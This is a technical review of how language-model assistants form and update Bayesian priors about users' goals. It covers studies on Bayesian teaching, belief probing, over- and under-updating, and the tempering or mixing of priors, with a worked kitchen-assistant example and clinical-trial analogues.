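The Bayesian Assistant produces better students than the oracle, even though it is often wrong and the oracle is always right. A plausible explanation is that the oracle uses information the student will never have. Suppose two-thirds of the users who fit the conversation so far want flight A and one-third want flight B. The oracle recommends A in some training conversations and B in others, and nothing the student can see explains the difference. The Bayesian Assistant's recommendation depends only on the visible choices, so the same conversation always gets the same answer. It also changes its recommendations as choices accumulate, which the student needs to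 learn to do. The oracle is right from the first round, before the user has revealed anything, so its conversations contain no examples of this updating.

With unlimited data, a student of the oracle could learn the two-thirds and one-third split and recommend A too. Bayesian teaching would then mainly be a more efficient way to learn. The researchers saw no significant improvement from more training conversations, which suggests that efficiency isn't the only difference, but they don't report that test separately for each teacher.

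Two control experiments with Gemma rule out simpler explanations. In the first, a student trained on an oracle that gave a random wrong answer 40% of the time reached only 45% accuracy, so mistakes alone don't help. The second showed that the teacher's prior doesn't have to be correct. The student reached 71% when the Bayesian Assistant started from Gemma's own stated expectations instead of equal probabilities, and 66% when the assistant started from the opposite of those expectations.

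The training also improved accuracy on tasks the models hadn't seen. On hotel recommendations, models that learned from the Bayesian Assistant reached 59% to 66% accuracy, compared with 36% to 41% for the untrained models. On shopping for real products, where it is hard to list every possible preference, they reached 69% to 73%, compared with 43% to 59%. Models trained directly on shopping reached 81% to 84%.

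### Looking for the beliefs inside the models

Good recommendations don't prove that a model has beliefs about the user and acts on them. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) uses four measures to look for such beliefs in the models that Qiu and colleagues trained, mainly Gemma.

Agreement is the share of cases in which a model recommends the same flight as the Bayesian Assistant. To measure a model's beliefs, the researchers trained linear probes to read the probability of each preference from its activations, then compared these probabilities with the Bayesian Assistant's after four rounds. They report the difference as a KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match.

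To test whether the model uses what the probes find, they inserted a belief into its activations. They averaged the activations from 500 conversations in which the Bayesian Assistant was most confident that the user had a certain preference, such as for cheap flights, and blended this average into the activations for a new conversation. The model's recommendation should then change when the Bayesian Assistant's would change under the same belief, and otherwise stay the same. A model that never changes its recommendation scores 0.5 on this test. Finally, they used ordinary code to choose the flight based on the probed beliefs, to see whether the model fails to use information it has.

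| Measure (Gemma 2 9B) | Bayesian teaching | Oracle teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the Bayesian Assistant | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Divergence of probed beliefs (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Response to an inserted belief | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Agreement when code uses the probed beliefs | 0.86 | 0.78 |

Code adds only 0.02 to the Bayesian-taught model's agreement, so the remaining errors come mostly from its beliefs. This is what Tsvilodub and colleagues mean by "as Bayesian as their beliefs allow". The oracle-taught model gains 0.09, so it has information about the user that its recommendations don't use.

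This claim is narrow because the comparison with code tests only the step from a belief to a recommendation. It doesn't test whether the model gave its earlier belief and the user's latest choice their proper weights in reaching that belief. The model is also overconfident. It gives its recommended flight an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.46 for the Bayesian Assistant's top-ranked flight.

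The pattern is weaker in other models. For Qwen, inserting a belief had almost no effect, and code improved agreement by 0.07 after Bayesian teaching and 0.06 after oracle teaching, so the contrast between the two teachers nearly disappears. All the evidence comes from one highly structured task and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Linear probes can also miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form.

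The model's beliefs were spread across many positions and layers, which is the most relevant result for anyone who wants to adjust its prior. Changing the activations at a single word and layer did nothing, so the researchers had to change 33 positions in eight layers. They also restricted which parts of the conversation the model could use. Agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.56 when the model had to carry its conclusions forward from round to round, but only to 0.68 when it could look back at all the earlier choices together. This suggests that the model mostly reassesses the whole conversation at once and doesn't store a running posterior that an engineer could find and edit.

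### Do models cling to their priors?

"Clinging" can describe two different faults. Suppose an assistant's odds between two goals follow Bayes' rule except for a weight λ on the prior and a weight $w$ on the evidence:

$$\log\frac{q(g_1)}{q(g_2)}=\lambda\log\frac{P(g_1)}{P(g_2)}+w\sum_i\log\frac{P(a_i\mid g_1)}{P(a_i\mid g_2)}$$

Correct updating has λ = $w$ = 1. In the kitchen example, the odds after five informative actions should be 3.5 to 1 for broth. An assistant that still favors coffee by 16 to 1 could be giving the evidence half its proper weight ($w$ = 0.5) or giving the prior too much weight (λ ≈ 1.6). A single answer isn't enough to tell which error it is making, and flattening the prior is the right fix only if the prior has too much weight.

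Gemma's poor accuracy with unusual travelers seems to come from sticking to its initial guesses, but other experiments point the other way. The most detailed is *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, in which Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, search for good proteins, catalysts and reaction conditions. At each step a model proposed a batch of experiments, saw the results from an existing dataset, and proposed another batch. One version of the prompt gave the full chemical names, another replaced the names with generic labels but kept chemical properties such as charge and size, and a third removed the chemistry altogether. The three versions changed what the model could assume before seeing any results, while the dataset stayed the same.

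A separate language model read each reasoning trace and estimated how probable the searching model thought it was that each option belonged to the best candidate. The analysis then relies on the fact that a rational agent can't predict the direction of its own next change of mind. If it expected to become more confident, it should be more confident already. For a belief $b_t$ at step $t$,

$$E[b_{t+1}\mid b_t]=b_t$$

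so a regression of each change in belief on the previous belief should have a slope of zero. A positive slope means that strong beliefs tend to get stronger, which is entrenchment. A negative slope means that they tend to collapse, which is overreaction. Akke and colleagues found negative slopes in all three versions of the prompt and at every step. The first update was about three times as large as the later ones, so the first results seem to have overwritten most of the prior.

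Measurement error can produce a negative slope by itself. If an estimate of $b_t$ is too high by $e$, the measured change to the next belief is too low by the same $e$. A perfect updater would then seem to have a slope of

$$-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{\mathrm{Var}(b_t)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

Akke and colleagues corrected for this and still found overreaction. But changes in belief are unpredictable only if the starting beliefs are right on average. If a model starts out overconfident, its strong beliefs will collapse when the data arrive, even if it updates correctly. So some of the large first update may come from bad priors rather than too much trust in the data. However, overconfident priors about chemistry can't explain the negative slopes in the prompts without any chemistry.

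Models can also fail to correct a particular prior belief even when they show no entrenchment on average. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the best ligand in one of the reaction datasets, even with reasoning or statistical tools, so they had little chance to see evidence in its favor. A flight assistant is safer in this respect because it sees which flight the user chooses even when it recommended another. An assistant that makes coffee without seeing what the user would have chosen may never learn that they wanted broth.

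According to Akke and colleagues, He and colleagues (2025) found the opposite result. Models forecasting events or reviewing academic papers drifted back toward their priors as they kept reasoning. The measurement error described above can't have caused this drift, because it would have hidden it. But Akke and colleagues point out that these models weren't receiving new data. Models that become entrenched when they reason longer about the same information needn't do so when they watch a user act.

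Three other results don't fit either simple explanation. *AutoDiscovery* (2025), on automated scientific discovery, found that models dropped a strong prior once the prompt contained evidence. A May 2026 study of strategic play found that updating got worse over long interactions. *BED-LLM* (2025), mainly about choosing which questions to ask, found that models' beliefs could be inconsistent with answers already in the prompt. The review *Everything Is Prediction* notes that language models' predictions can depend on the order of the examples in the prompt, which violates Bayes' rule when the examples are interchangeable. But reordering the user's choices didn't significantly change the accuracy of either trained version of Gemma.

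The evidence doesn't support a general rule that language models rely too heavily on their priors. Gemma seems to underuse a traveler's choices, while newer models overreact to chemical data, and the studies differ in the models, the task and the way they measure belief. A designer who assumes this rule and weakens a model's prior could make its errors worse if it already overreacts to new data.

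### Updating inside the prompt or outside it

An assistant can update its guess about the user's goal in two ways. The simpler is to put the user's history in the prompt and ask the model what the user wants. The model returns something like a posterior, but λ and $w$ are unknown and may change with the wording, the goals or the length of the conversation. A designer could estimate them by varying the prior and the evidence separately across many conversations, but would have to repeat this for every new model.

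The alternative is to ask the model for its prior once, before showing it any of the user's actions, and then apply Bayes' rule in ordinary code. Both weights are 1 unless the designer changes them. The prior has to come first because a model that has already been shown the soup bowl may factor it into the "prior", and the code would then count the bowl twice.

The control experiment with Gemma's own prior is the closest the flight study comes to a direct comparison. Gemma was 37% accurate when it did the updating inside its prompt. It reached 71% after training on recommendations from the Bayesian Assistant, which started from Gemma's stated prior and did the updating in code. Gemma's prior did little harm when code handled the evidence. The comparison is indirect because 71% is the trained Gemma's accuracy, not the program's, and Gemma's stated prior may differ from the one it uses.

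Moving only the last step into code, and leaving the updating to the model, helps less. After five rounds, Qiu and colleagues asked the untrained models to rate the user's preferences, then had code choose the flight from those ratings. Accuracy rose from 37% to 48% for Gemma and from 51% to 57% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but fell from 37% to 34% for Qwen.

Akke and colleagues tried something similar for their chemical searches. They removed past results from the prompt and let the model access them only through a statistical tool. The model then explored more widely, in line with its stated intentions, but its overall performance didn't clearly improve. A strong model may also update well without help, as GPT-4o did in the lunch experiment by Gelpí and colleagues.

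*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains a language model on the answers of a Bayesian program and has the model write out its beliefs before it acts. When recommending films, the model writes the estimated weight of each of the user's preferences and a score for each film, then recommends the film with the highest score. A designer can read these beliefs and check them against the user's choices. But because the model produces the beliefs, changing the weight of the prior would probably require changing the Bayesian program and retraining the model.

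Tsvilodub and colleagues' inserted beliefs come closest to an adjustable prior inside a model, but they are imprecise. In a tuning test on flight duration, a weak insertion produced the right change in 44% of the cases that needed one, and a full replacement did so in 96%. But of the recommendations that should have stayed the same, the share that stayed the same fell from 95% to 77%. Code can change λ without such side effects.

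A weakness of explicit updating is that the designer must supply the list of goals and the likelihoods. This was easy for 624 simulated travelers but is hard for online shopping, where the Bayesian-taught models worked without a list. The likelihoods can also be badly wrong. The Bayesian Assistant assumes that people always choose the flight that best fits their preferences, so a single inconsistent choice can permanently rule out a person's true preferences. In each round, the real participants chose the flight that best fit their stated preferences only about 60% of the time. With these participants, the Bayesian-taught models were more accurate than the Bayesian Assistant itself.

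## Tempering and mixing the prior: a kitchen assistant and an unusual breakfast

When ordinary code does the updating, the language-model prior is a list of probabilities, and a designer who distrusts them can change them before the user acts. *Tempering* makes the probabilities more even. *Mixing* blends them with a second prior, which can give every goal the same probability or come from the user's history. Statisticians use similar tools when they borrow from old data that may not fit a new case. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) mentions power priors, from 2000, and robust mixtures, from 2014.

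The kitchen example shows how these remedies differ. Its made-up numbers illustrate the arithmetic and don't measure real users or a real language model. The prior gives coffee a probability of 0.90, tea 0.08, hot chocolate 0.019 and broth 0.001. Each telling action divides the odds of coffee to broth by 5, so broth overtakes coffee at the fifth.

### Flattening the prior

Tempering raises every prior probability to a power λ between 0 and 1, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

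$$P_\lambda(g)=\frac{P(g)^\lambda}{\sum_{g'}P(g')^\lambda}$$

The denominator is the same for all goals, so it cancels when two goals are compared:

$$\log\frac{P_\lambda(g_1)}{P_\lambda(g_2)}=\lambda\,\log\frac{P(g_1)}{P(g_2)}$$

At λ = 1 the prior is unchanged, and at λ = 0 all goals become equally likely. At λ = 0.5 every odds ratio becomes its square root, so the odds of coffee to broth fall from 900 to 30. Each telling action then divides the odds by 5, to 6, 1.2 and 0.24, so broth overtakes coffee at the third action. The number of actions needed, before rounding up, is proportional to λ, so halving λ reduces it from 4.2 to 2.1.

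*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) uses the same exponent to describe how much a word's general frequency influences a language model's choice of the next word. In the language model, the exponent depends on the input, and it can exceed 1, which sharpens the prior, or drop below 0, which reverses it. Tempering the prior in code instead keeps λ at the value the designer chose.

Tempering is the right correction for overconfidence in which extreme odds are wrong by a larger factor than moderate ones. If λ = 0.5 is correct, odds of 900 should have been 30, while odds of 9 should have been 3. Treating repeated evidence as independent produces errors like this. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates the size of the error when each report about a hidden yes-or-no fact is right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent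 reports if their errors are independent, 1.70 if the correlation between their being right is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and one if they are copies. Someone who had counted all three in full could correct the log-odds in the last three cases by multiplying them by 0.57, 0.42 and 0.33 respectively. A language model's training text also contains repetition, so the model's odds may be too extreme for the same reason, but this is a guess. A single λ would fit only if repetition affected all the goals to a similar degree.

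### Mixing in equal probabilities

The uniform mixture assumes instead that the language model sometimes knows nothing useful about the user. With probability 1 − ε its prior applies, and with probability ε all $n$ goals are equally likely:

$$P_\varepsilon(g)=(1-\varepsilon)\,P(g)+\frac{\varepsilon}{n}$$

With ε = 0.2 and four drinks, each drink keeps 80% of its old probability and gains 0.05. Coffee gets 0.77 and broth 0.051, so the odds of coffee over broth start at about 15. The first telling action reduces them to 3 and the second to 0.6, so broth is more likely than coffee after two telling actions.

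On these figures, the mixture looks like a slightly stronger version of tempering, but the two differ more clearly when the language model is more confident. The table shows which telling action makes broth more probable than coffee, with coffee's original probability still about 0.90.

| Broth's original probability | Unmodified | Tempered, λ = 0.5 | Mixed, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | fifth | third | second |
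| 1 in a million | ninth | fifth | second |
| 0 | never | never | second |

Tempering can't rescue a goal with probability zero, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. The mixture can, because $P(g)$ is never negative and so every goal has a probability of at least ε/$n$. The most probable goal can have at most 1 − ε + ε/$n$, which limits the odds against any goal to

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/n}{\varepsilon/n}=1+\frac{n(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

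In the kitchen example, this limit is 17. Two telling actions divide the odds by 25, which brings them below 1, so two are always enough, however wrong the language model's guess about broth was.

The floor gets lower as the list gets longer. With 400 goals it is 0.0005, and a user whose goal the language model had ruled out would need five telling actions. The odds also depend on how the designer divides up the goals. If the list contained three equally likely kinds of coffee instead of one, the odds of any coffee to broth would rise from 15 to 24 under the mixture and from 30 to 52 under tempering, while the unmodified odds would stay at 900. Giving all goals equal probabilities therefore favors whatever the designer listed in more detail.

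The floor also raises the probability of goals that should stay improbable. Under the mixture, a goal at one in a million gets 0.0500 and a goal at one in a thousand gets 0.0508, which removes almost all of the difference the language model assigned between them. Tempering keeps the odds between them at about 32 to 1. This matters for goals that fit nearly any behavior, such as wanting every object in the house. MindZero needed a prior to keep that goal improbable, and a high floor would partly undo the prior's effect.

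In *HINT-Blimp* (Koley, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026), every goal keeps a minimum posterior probability. People steer a robotic blimp toward one of several goals by pushing it or giving spoken directions. The software represents its belief as a large set of hypotheses, and after each push or command it copies those that fit and discards those that don't. It always keeps a minimum number per goal, because otherwise one misleading cue could permanently eliminate the true goal. If it keeps $m$ of $N$ hypotheses for each of $K$ goals, this is roughly a uniform mixture with ε = $Km/N$, applied after every cue. A mixture applied only once, to the prior, gives less protection later in the morning. After ten actions that suggest coffee, the odds against broth are long again, and new evidence has to overcome them if the user then changes their mind.

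*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a paper on language models playing Twenty Questions, takes the opposite approach when calculating a reference posterior. It drops a candidate if any answer so far has a probability of 0.2 or less under that candidate. In the kitchen example, this rule would eliminate coffee as soon as the person took a soup bowl, because a coffee drinker takes one with probability 0.1.

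Koley and colleagues also tested bad priors, in a simulation with eight goals and 40 trials per condition. The blimp needed 1.75 interactions on average to find the right goal from a uniform prior, 1.45 when the prior gave the right goal 40%, and 1.88 when it gave 40% to the goal farthest from the right one. They conclude that one informative cue can overcome a bad starting point. But their bad prior was mild. It split the other 60% among seven goals, so the right goal started at about 0.086, and the favored wrong goal was less than five times as likely. In the kitchen, a single telling action would more than cancel that. The researchers also set the priors by hand, so we can learn little from the test about a language model that favors the wrong goal by 900 to 1.

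### The price for coffee drinkers

Flattening the prior makes the assistant less sure about users who want what most people want. Before any action, its probability of coffee falls from 0.90 to 0.68 under tempering and 0.77 under the mixture. If a coffee drinker then takes a soup bowl for their cereal, the odds of coffee over broth are 180 to 1 under the unmodified prior, 6 to 1 under the tempered prior and 3 to 1 under the mixed one. An assistant that starts the coffee machine only when coffee has a probability of at least 0.75 would start it under the unmodified prior (0.896) but not under the other two (0.62 and 0.64).

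How much this costs overall depends on whether the language model was right about the population. Suppose it was, and consider a million breakfasts that each begin with a run of telling actions or don't:

- Two in a row occur on 9,000 coffee mornings and 250 broth mornings. The mixed prior switches to broth on all of them.
- Three in a row occur on 900 coffee mornings and 125 broth mornings, and the tempered prior switches.
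- The unmodified prior waits for five in a row, when broth is the better bet.

Both remedies therefore cause many more mistakes than they prevent, because the prior needed no correction. If broth is really the goal on one morning in fifty, the assistant should switch at the third telling action. It does so with tempering, but switches one action too early with the mixture and two actions too late with the unmodified prior.

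This is partly due to the chosen settings, though. A designer who knew about the one morning in fifty would want odds of 45 to 1, and could get them with either λ ≈ 0.56 or ε ≈ 0.07. Both would switch at the third action. But the tempered prior would give coffee 0.72 and the mixed one 0.85, because tempering also unnecessarily raises tea from 0.08 to 0.18. When the worry is only that the language model underrates rare goals, the mixture fixes this while changing the other probabilities less. Tempering makes more sense when the whole list looks too confident, including the gap between coffee and tea.

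### A prior from the user's own mornings

Neither remedy so far uses any information about this particular user. A behavior-only prior uses nothing else. If the user has wanted goal $g$ on $c_g$ of $N$ past mornings, then

$$P_H(g)=\frac{c_g+1}{N+n}$$

The added 1 counts as one imaginary morning for each goal, so a drink the user has never had doesn't get probability zero. After six broth mornings and two coffee mornings, broth has probability 7/12, or 0.58, and coffee has 3/12, or 0.25. Tea and hot chocolate have 0.08 each. The assistant now rates broth the most likely goal before the user has touched anything.

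With no history, the formula gives 1/$n$ to every goal, so on the first morning, mixing the language model's prior with the user's history is the same as mixing it with equal probabilities. Each later morning adjusts the mix to the user's habits. After the eight mornings above, an equal mix of the two priors gives coffee (0.90 + 0.25)/2 = 0.575 and broth 0.292. The odds are about 2 to 1 for coffee, so one action that strongly suggests broth is enough to reverse them.

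Imaginary observations can also carry the language model's opinion. Huang (2025), in *LLM-Prior*, had Gemini 2.5 write priors for the bias of a coin. Told that nothing was known about the coin, it chose the equivalent of adding one head and one tail to the count, as in the formula above. Told that someone was quite confident the coin was fair, it chose five of each. After eight real heads and two tails, the most probable share of heads was 0.80 with the first prior and 0.67 with the second. For breakfast, the language model's probabilities could supply $m$ imaginary mornings:

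$$\frac{c_g+m\,P(g)}{N+m}$$

With $m$ = 4, the same history gives broth 0.50 and coffee 0.47. The language model's share of the result is $m/(N+m)$, which is a third after eight mornings and under 4% after a hundred. It falls at the same rate for every user, including the coffee drinkers whose choice the language model predicted correctly from the start.

A behavior-only prior gives no guidance in a new situation, such as the user's first breakfast in a hotel, where a language model could still make a sensible guess. Separate counts for weekdays, weekends and holidays would help a little, but each count would then include fewer mornings. If the assistant makes coffee because it guessed coffee, and then records a coffee morning, its history will just reproduce the language model's prior. It should count only mornings on which it found out what the user wanted, or else split each uncertain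 morning's count among the possible breakfasts in proportion to their posterior probabilities.

### Letting the weights change

The weights in a mixture don't have to stay where the designer put them. If component $k$ has weight $w_k$ and gave probability $P_k(x)$ to something the assistant then observed, Bayes' rule applies to the weights as it does to the goals:

$$w_k'=\frac{w_k\,P_k(x)}{\sum_j w_j\,P_j(x)}$$

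This already happens within a single morning. Two telling actions have probability 0.010 under the language-model prior and 0.070 under the uniform one, so they reduce the language model's weight from 0.80 to 0.37, which is why the mixture switches so quickly. In effect, the user's surprising behavior counts as evidence against the language model as well as evidence for broth.

Tempering, by contrast, keeps the discount at λ however badly the language model is doing. The uniform mixture is an arithmetic average of the language-model prior and equal probabilities, while tempering is a geometric average of the same two, with weights λ and 1 − λ. In his analysis of how to combine several priors, Huang recommends a weighted geometric average over a weighted arithmetic one, mainly because it gives the same answer whether one combines the priors before seeing the evidence or the posteriors afterwards.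 This suits a committee that wants a consistent procedure. But a designer who wants trust to depend on performance should prefer the arithmetic average, which is equally consistent as long as the weights follow Bayes' rule.

If the assistant carries the weights over from one morning to the next, they can change very fast. Suppose the language model starts with 0.8 and the uniform prior with 0.2, and the user turns out to want broth. The language model gave that a probability of 0.001 and the uniform prior 0.25, so the new weight is

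$$\frac{0.8\times0.001}{0.8\times0.001+0.2\times0.25}\approx0.016$$

The next morning, coffee starts at 0.26 and broth at 0.25, as if the language model had hardly been consulted.

The drop in the language model's weight after one cup of broth follows from the starting weights, though it seems extreme when perhaps the user just had a guest or a cold. Giving the uniform prior a weight of 0.2 means assuming that one user in five is equally likely to want any of the four drinks. Among a million new users, 200,000 would be of this sort, and 50,000 of them would want broth on the first morning, compared with 800 of the other 800,000. Anyone who finds the drop absurd probably thinks 0.2 is too high. With a starting weight of 0.004, one broth morning would leave the two components about equally likely. The drop is also reversible, since each coffee morning multiplies the odds in the language model's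 favor by 0.90/0.25 = 3.6, and five of them would more than restore its original weight.

The guest and the cold reveal a gap in the model, because neither component describes a typical coffee drinker having an unusual day. If the designer changes the language-model component so that on one morning in ten the user is equally likely to want any of the drinks, it gives broth a probability of 0.026. The component's weight after one broth morning is then 0.29 instead of 0.016, and a second broth morning would reduce it to 0.04. Even that drop may be too fast, because a cold lasts for days, and consecutive broth mornings during a cold are no more independent than two actions that carry out one choice.

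The original probability of 0.001 for broth could mean either that one person in a thousand has broth every morning or that everyone has it one morning in a thousand. Both readings give the same prediction on the first day. After one broth morning, the first makes broth almost certain on later mornings, while the second leaves it at 0.001. A language model's list of probabilities doesn't show which reading is correct, and the update above assumes the second. Adding a behavior-only component covers much of the first, because that component raises its probability for whatever this user keeps choosing.

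### A limit on the cost of a bad component

Learned weights come with a guarantee about *log loss*. Each morning's log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the drink the user turned out to want. It is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and it is 6.9 when the user wanted broth and broth had a probability of one in a thousand.

Let $P_k(x_{1:T})$ be the product of component $k$'s forecasts for the drinks wanted on mornings 1 to $T$. The updated mixture's forecasts have a product $M$ of their own. Each forecast equals the ratio

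$$\frac{\sum_k w_k P_k(x_{1:t})}{\sum_k w_k P_k(x_{1:t-1})}$$

where the $w_k$ are the starting weights. When these ratios are multiplied together, everything cancels except the last numerator, so $M(x_{1:T})=\sum_k w_k P_k(x_{1:T})$. No term in that sum is negative, which means that the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. Taking minus the logarithm gives

$$-\log M(x_{1:T})\;\le\;-\log P_k(x_{1:T})+\log\frac{1}{w_k}$$

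The mixture's total loss exceeds that of any component by at most the natural log of one over that component's starting weight. This bound is 0.22 for a weight of 0.8 and 1.61 for a weight of 0.2. It applies to the total over all mornings, so the average excess it allows per morning shrinks toward zero as the number of mornings grows.

The next table shows the results of applying this to two invented users over eight mornings. One has broth six times and coffee twice, and the other has coffee every time. Lower values are better.

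| Prior | Six broth, two coffee | Eight coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, unmodified | 41.7 | 0.8 |
| Tempered, λ = 0.5 | 23.5 | 3.1 |
| Uniform mixture, weights fixed at 0.8 and 0.2 | 18.4 | 2.1 |
| Uniform mixture, weights learned from 0.8 and 0.2 | 12.7 | 1.1 |
| Equal probabilities | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Behavior-only | 8.4 | 5.1 |
| Language model and behavior-only, weights learned from 0.5 each | 9.1 | 1.5 |

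Learning the weights helps both users. The last row is the most useful because it comes within 0.7 of the better component for each user, without our having to know in advance which kind of user we have. Real data can be messier, but on regression problems Zou and Liu also found that a mixture weighted by the evidence was safer than a rule that either trusts the language model or rejects it.

The guarantee only limits how much worse the mixture can do than its best component. If the user has broth on weekends and coffee on weekdays, none of these priors predicts it well, and neither will any mixture of them. Adding a component for weekends adds little loss, since the total loss of a mixture of sixteen equally weighted components is at most log 16 = 2.8 more than that of the best one. But the guarantee doesn't cover a component with a weight of zero, because no evidence can raise that weight,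 just as no evidence can raise a prior of zero on broth.

Log loss measures forecasts, but the user cares whether the assistant does the right thing. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for decisions in *Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference*. Their system, HARP, assigns work to several agents whose preferences it can't see. A language model helps with the likelihoods, while code keeps a probability for each possible preference and updates it by Bayes' rule. *Regret* is the reward lost compared with a planner that knew all the preferences. When every action helps to tell the candidate preferences apart, total regret stays below a constant that grows with the logarithm of one over the smallest prior probability. For the kitchen, that logarithm is 6.9 with the unmodified prior, 3.8 with the tempered one and 3.0 with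 the mixed one. These figures help set a worst-case limit on regret and don't predict the actual regret.

A sharp prior reduces regret if it is right, but Shi and colleagues point out that a confidently wrong belief is worse than an uninformed one. In their ride-hailing simulation, a dispatcher did worse when accurate beliefs about drivers were assigned to the wrong drivers than when it started with a uniform prior. The simulation didn't use a language model's guesses as the prior, so it doesn't show how often language models are confidently wrong.

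The condition that actions must be informative isn't always met. When the same plan is best under almost every candidate preference, HARP keeps choosing it, gets no new evidence, and its belief doesn't change. A kitchen assistant that always makes coffee has the same problem. No scheme for learning weights works unless the true goal is revealed on some mornings. An extended version of HARP gives the planner a bonus for assignments that help distinguish the candidates. In an experiment with a game about contributing to a shared fund, removing that bonus raised average regret from 0.36 to 0.99 when DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied the scores.

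### Counting the same mornings twice

A designer can bring a user's history into the calculation by describing past mornings in the language model's prompt, counting them in a behavior-only prior, or including them in the likelihood along with today's actions. Any one of these is legitimate, but if the same mornings enter in two places and the code multiplies the results, it counts the same evidence twice.

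Suppose the language model's prior and the behavior-only prior are both based on the same eight mornings, and both favor broth over coffee by 7 to 3. Multiplying them gives odds of 49 to 9, or about 5.4 to 1, because it counts the eight mornings twice. This doubles the log-odds, whereas tempering shrinks them. Averaging the two priors leaves the odds at 7 to 3. A mixture can therefore include several components based on the same history, because it treats them as alternative forecasts and doesn't add up their evidence.

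Learning the weights creates a less obvious version of the problem. Each component must forecast a morning before it sees the outcome. In the table above, the behavior-only prior predicts the first morning with no data, the second from one morning, and so on, for a total loss of 8.4. If the designer instead computed the counts from all eight mornings and scored them on the same mornings, the loss would appear to be 6.0. That difference would inflate the component's weight relative to the others by a factor of 11. The same problem arises if a language model's prompt contains the mornings on which the designer tests it.

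Shao and colleagues tested four recent language models with an instruction meant to stop them from counting evidence twice. In each problem, two sources gave three reports each about a hidden fact, and the instruction was to count only the earliest report from each source. The prompt also stated how strongly the reports depended on one another, so the researchers could calculate the exact posterior.

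Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 problems in which the reports' errors were independent, which raised their average squared distance from the exact posterior by 0.044. That corresponds to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. Nearly all of it came from the rule itself, so their answers had been almost exact without it. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction increased the squared error by 0.030 when the errors were independent and reduced it by 0.030 when the reports were copies. Whether such a warning helps therefore depends on the model and on how much the reports overlap, and an assistant given a user's history isn't told the amount of overlap.

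Counting the history only once is more reliable. *APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) does this with a robot that puts groceries in a refrigerator. A language model reads two demonstrations by the user and proposes several preferences that fit them, such as a shelf for fruit. All candidates start with the same probability, and only the user's answers to new questions change it. The demonstrations already determined which candidates are on the list, so they aren't counted again. The language model still has influence because it wrote the list, and the method assumes that the list includes the true preference or one that leads to equally good plans.

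Where the history should go depends on what the assistant has to predict. For predicting breakfast in the same kitchen, counts are easy to check and hard to misread. Unlike counts, a language model can infer from six mornings of broth that the user might like something savory on a train. If the history goes into the prompt for that reason, the code should either leave it out of every other factor or treat the language model's answer as another component of the mixture and score that answer only on later mornings.

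## Language-model priors in small-data regression: tests of when to trust them

Zou and Liu measured how good language models' priors are in practice and which remedy works best when they are bad, neither of which the kitchen example can show. They asked language models for priors for regressions on real datasets and compared three safeguards: using the data to decide how much weight the prior gets, accepting or rejecting the prior outright, and mixing it with a vague prior.

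A linear regression predicts an outcome, such as the price of a house, by multiplying each feature, such as floor area or age, by a coefficient and adding the results. Each coefficient is the amount the prediction changes when its feature rises by one unit and the others stay the same. Estimates of eight coefficients from only 20 sales are very noisy, so a sensible prior could help a lot.

### Tools from clinical trials

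Statisticians had a version of this problem long before language models. A new clinical trial needs fewer placebo patients if it can borrow results from earlier trials, but the earlier patients may have been different. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, proposed discounting the old data by an exponent. If $D_0$ is the old data and $\theta$ is the unknown quantity, such as the share of patients who respond, the power prior is

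$$\pi(\theta\mid D_0,a_0)\propto L(\theta\mid D_0)^{a_0}\,\pi_0(\theta),\qquad 0\le a_0\le 1$$

Here $L$ is the likelihood of the old data and $\pi_0$ is the statisticians' prior before seeing any data. At $a_0 = 0$ the analysis ignores the old trial, and at $a_0 = 1$ it gives each old patient as much weight as a new one. For values in between, *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* explains that an analysis with $n_0$ old patients in effect includes $a_0 n_0$ of them. The main criticism, according to the same paper, is that the exponent $a_0$ is hard to choose. One response is to treat it as unknown and give it its own prior.

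Tempering applies the exponent to the whole goal prior, while a power prior applies it only to the old data and not to $\pi_0$. The results agree if $\pi_0$ is flat. A bigger difference is that the trial's exponent applies to a known number of patients, whereas nobody knows how many breakfasts a language model's 0.90 for coffee is based on.

Schmidli and colleagues proposed robust mixtures in 2014. For a response rate, the formula in *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* is

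$$p(\theta)=w_R\,\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)+(1-w_R)\,p_{\text{old}}(\theta)$$

Beta(1,1) treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and $w_R$ is the probability that the old patients and the new trial conflict. This has the same form as the uniform mixture over goals, with $w_R$ in place of ε. *Multivariate Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing for Repeated Measures Data* notes that statisticians often pick the weight to keep the trial's error rates acceptable rather than to match their beliefs. Both tools are still in use. The software package *bayprior* (2026) offers them for the checks that regulators see, and its example gives the vague part a weight of 0.20.

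A flat prior is a natural choice for a response rate, which has to lie between 0 and 1. But a regression coefficient can be any number, so someone has to decide how wide to make the vague part of the mixture. If it is extremely wide, it spreads its probability so thinly that it predicts any particular dataset badly, and the mixture will hardly ever give it much weight. Lengthening the list of goals in the kitchen example has a similar effect.

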